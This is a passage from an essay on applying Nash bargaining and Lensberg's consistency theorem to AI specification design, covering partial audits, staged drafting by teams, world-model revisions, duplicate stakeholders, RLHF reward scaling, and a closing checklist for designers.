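This problem arises whenever there are fewer certified policies than stakeholders. Lotteries over $k$ policies can vary in at most $k-1$ independent directions, but a smooth boundary for $n$ stakeholders requires $n-1$ of them. Every efficient agreement then lies at a kink, where partial audits are unreliable.

The weighted sum reveals the error. At $p=\tfrac13$ the gains are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, and policy A scores $3+3=6$, which exceeds 4. An auditor should therefore use partial audits to find mistakes and the weighted sum over all parties to confirm there are none.

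Partial audits would also suit AI systems that imitate bargaining. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) prompts a language model to simulate a negotiation among all stakeholders, including those absent from the situation. An experimenter could fix one stakeholder's terms in a second prompt and check whether the others still get the same terms as before.

### Dividing the drafting among teams

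Several teams can use the same formula, as Lensberg advised public agencies to do. For the Nash solution, the formula is the sum of the logarithms of stakeholders' gains. But the teams shouldn't each solve a separate bargaining problem. Suppose two teams draft separate parts of a specification, and the gains from the parts add up. Part 1 can give the city and the factories any gains $y_1$ and $y_2$ with $y_1+y_2\le 6$, and part 2 any gains with $y_1+2y_2\le 6$. If each team applies the Nash solution to its own part, the gains are $(3,3)$ and $(3,1.5)$, or $(6,4.5)$ in total. If part 1 served only the factories and part 2 only the city, the total would be $(6,6)$, which is better for the factories and no worse for the city.

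The teams can find this outcome by redrafting in turn. Each leaves the other's text alone and maximises the product of total gains.

| Step | Gains from part 1 | Gains from part 2 | Total gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | (3, 1.5) | (6, 4.5) | 27 |
| Team 2 redrafts | (3, 3) | (4.5, 0.75) | (7.5, 3.75) | 28.1 |
| Team 1 redrafts | (1.125, 4.875) | (4.5, 0.75) | (5.625, 5.625) | 31.6 |
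| Team 2 redrafts | (1.125, 4.875) | (6, 0) | (7.125, 4.875) | 34.7 |
| Team 1 redrafts | (0, 6) | (6, 0) | (6, 6) | 36 |

Treutlein proves a result that helps to explain the improvement. When agents' contributions add up, the outcome is efficient if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, and on smooth sets it is inefficient if their weights differ. At the end of the table, both teams give each stakeholder a weight of one sixth, which is one divided by that stakeholder's gain. Neither team's part can add more than 1 to the weighted total, so no specification can score more than 2. The final specification scores 2, so it is the Nash solution.

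The same reasoning works for any number of teams and stakeholders. If no team can raise the product of the stakeholders' gains by changing its own part, the whole specification is the Nash solution, even at a kink. This requires that each stakeholder's total gain is the sum of their gains from the parts, and that every draft of one part is compatible with every draft of the others. Two teams that set a grid's normal schedule and its emergency rules probably can't assume both conditions hold.

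### Stakeholders who stay exposed to the system

A bricklayer who has been paid can ignore what happens to the house, but the wind farms remain connected to the grid and rely on a constraint to protect their gain in each new optimisation. That constraint depends on the world model. If the model misses an effect on the wind farms, the constraint won't account for it, and the wind farms may no longer be taking part in the bargaining.

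A specification also consists of text, and fixing a clause differs from fixing a utility. Fixed text usually leaves the other parties fewer options, as when departing parties take goods with them. The Nash solution again stays the same as long as the agreed outcome is still available, but this guarantee fails if the wording excludes that outcome. Blair and Larson prove that when a model must build its statements from larger fixed blocks of text, the best available Nash product can fall by any factor.

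When the designer revises the world model, the same text can give a party a different utility. For example, the grid system follows policy C one ninth of the time. If new data show that C is worth 8 to the wind farms rather than 5, following C that often gives them more utility than the designer had calculated.

| What the designer keeps | City | Factories | Wind farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wind farms' gain | 4.83 | 4.83 | 2.33 |
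| The text, with its probabilities | 4.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Nothing (solves again for everyone) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before the revision, all three approaches gave the same result. Consistency can't determine which to use now, because it only compares problems derived from the same feasible set. If the designer keeps the wind farms' gain fixed, the city and the factories receive all the benefit of the discovery. Stakeholders should therefore agree in advance on what a revision reopens. The weighted sum can serve as the trigger for reopening, since C now scores about 3.86 against the gains under the existing text.

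Consistency also does not apply when the designer deletes a stakeholder's requirements, because that stakeholder leaves with nothing. The Nash solution can then harm some of the remaining stakeholders, as it harmed one of the workshop's neighbours when the other left with nothing.

Consistency also doesn't prevent a party from being counted twice. If the city registers as two districts with identical interests, its gain enters the product twice, and the outcome on the grid moves from $(4.67,\,4.67,\,2.33)$ to $(6.67,\,3.33,\,2)$. The new outcome passes every consistency test. Treutlein thinks that two agents who share a goal should count for more than one agent, and criticises the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for treating them as one. That seems right for two people but not for an organisation that can register as several parties. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the same danger in online voting,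 where one person may open several accounts.

### Safety limits, need and units

The Nash solution trades every factor in the product against every other. A one per cent loss for one party is acceptable whenever it gives another party a gain of more than one per cent. Limits that nobody should trade, such as the limit on blackouts, belong in the verifier's test. The theorem still applies if the remaining feasible set is convex.

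This is a reason for caution about letting ethical principles vote alongside or instead of people, an idea that Conitzer and colleagues raise. If a safety principle were a party alongside $n$ stakeholders in a Nash bargain over a shared resource, and each party's gain were proportional to what it received, the principle's share would be $1/(n+1)$. That is half with one stakeholder and a tenth with nine.

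Scale invariance raises a different moral problem because it prevents the rule from taking greater need into account. If one stakeholder would use a shared system for convenience and another for medical treatment, the Nash solution still gives them equal hours as long as each one's gain is proportional to time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in machine learning as a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser.

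The usual data make the choice easier to defend. In the standard model of RLHF, a person chooses one response over another 73 per cent of the time if their reward for it is higher by 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is higher by 2. A group can therefore have larger rewards just because its members answer more carefully. The size of the rewards is weak evidence of need, so a rule that ignores their scale loses little. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* calls scale invariance the only unnatural condition for its purposes, but keeps it because one task could otherwise dominate the rest.

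If the designer has a measure of need that stakeholders accept, such as income or years of healthy life, a power rule or leximin can use it and remain consistent. The designer could also add up the utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives the sum by assuming that individuals and society both maximise expected utility, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Adding utilities requires comparable units and can leave someone with nothing. A designer without such units can still give a stakeholder with a stronger claim more weight in the Nash product.

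Comparisons don't determine the zero point either, because adding a constant to all of a party's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same. Zhong and colleagues add one constant for everyone, large enough to make all the values positive, and acknowledge that it can affect the chosen policy. Suppose two policies have rewards of $(1,5)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$. The products are 5 and 6.25, so the equal policy has the larger product. Add 2 to every reward, and the products are 21 and 20.25, so the unequal policy does. With a very large constant, maximising the product is almost the same as maximising the sum. A designer who wants the Nash bargaining solution has to subtract what each stakeholder gets without an agreement, and must learn that from a source other than the comparisons.

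Stakeholders may also misreport. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to each give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want. Under the Nash solution, as the grid showed, a stakeholder can gain by exaggerating its fallback.

### Limited pools, single policies and rival systems

Lensberg's theorem assumes an unlimited pool of potential parties, but it can still apply to real projects, which have finitely many stakeholders. The pool contains everyone the rule might ever have to serve, not just the current stakeholders, so an unlimited pool fairly describes a procedure that accepts a list of any length. If the list has a maximum length, the theorem fails as stated, but adding continuity restores it for three or more potential parties.

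Non-convex sets are harder to dismiss. Zhong and colleagues allow only deterministic policies when they maximise Nash welfare, so their feasible set is a set of separate points, which is not convex. If the compromise in their three-response example were worth 0.4 to each side instead of 0.5, it would still win without lotteries, with a product of 0.16. With lotteries, it would lose to a coin toss between the two extremes, which would give each side 0.5 on average and a product of 0.25.

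Even then, the designer can settle requirements in stages, except when outcomes tie. Once the departed stakeholders' gains are fixed, they are a constant factor in the product whatever the shape of the set, so an outcome with the largest product still has the largest product. But the designer can no longer claim that only the Nash solution has this property, or that the outcome is unique.

When Blair and Larson need a single statement, they switch criteria and search for the one that is best for the least satisfied participant. On a measure of how poorly a statement fits that participant, their best search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four samples and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine, an earlier system for writing consensus statements. The search had an advantage because it optimised the measure used to score it. The criterion assumes that the models' probabilities are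 comparable between people.

Finally, stakeholders may have alternatives to a shared system. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two parties who will obtain separate AI systems if they can't agree on a policy for a shared one. With two parties, the designer can set the disagreement point to what the separate systems would be worth. With three, two might build a system together, so the problem is no longer pure bargaining. Conitzer and colleagues expect that a group poorly served by an existing system might do this.

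### A checklist for designers

Each row gives a condition for relying on Lensberg's theorem or for using consistency to work in stages, and an alternative if the condition fails.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| No group of stakeholders could deploy a system of its own. | Maximise the Nash product only over agreements that no group can block. |
| Stakeholders accept one estimate of what happens without an agreement. | Settle the estimate first, using evidence that doesn't come from the stakeholders alone. |
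| The verifier already enforces every limit that nobody should trade. | Move those limits out of the bargain and into the verifier's test. |
| Lotteries or schedules are acceptable, so the feasible set is convex. | Use the Nash product as a chosen criterion, with a published tie-break, and don't cite the theorem. |
| There is no accepted way to compare stakeholders' gains. | Use a power rule or leximin with the accepted measure. |
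| All stakeholders have equal claims, and none appears twice. | Merge duplicates, or use a weighted Nash product with reasons for the weights. |
| The rule must work for any number of stakeholders. | Require continuity, with at least three potential stakeholders. |
| Stakeholders' best possible gains should not affect their shares. | Use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and settle all the terms at once. |
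| The policies, world model and list of stakeholders are unchanged since the agreement. | For new policies or a revised model, run the weighted-sum test and solve again if it fails. For a new list, solve again. |
| Someone has checked the whole agreement, not just parts of it. | Run the weighted-sum test for all stakeholders together. |
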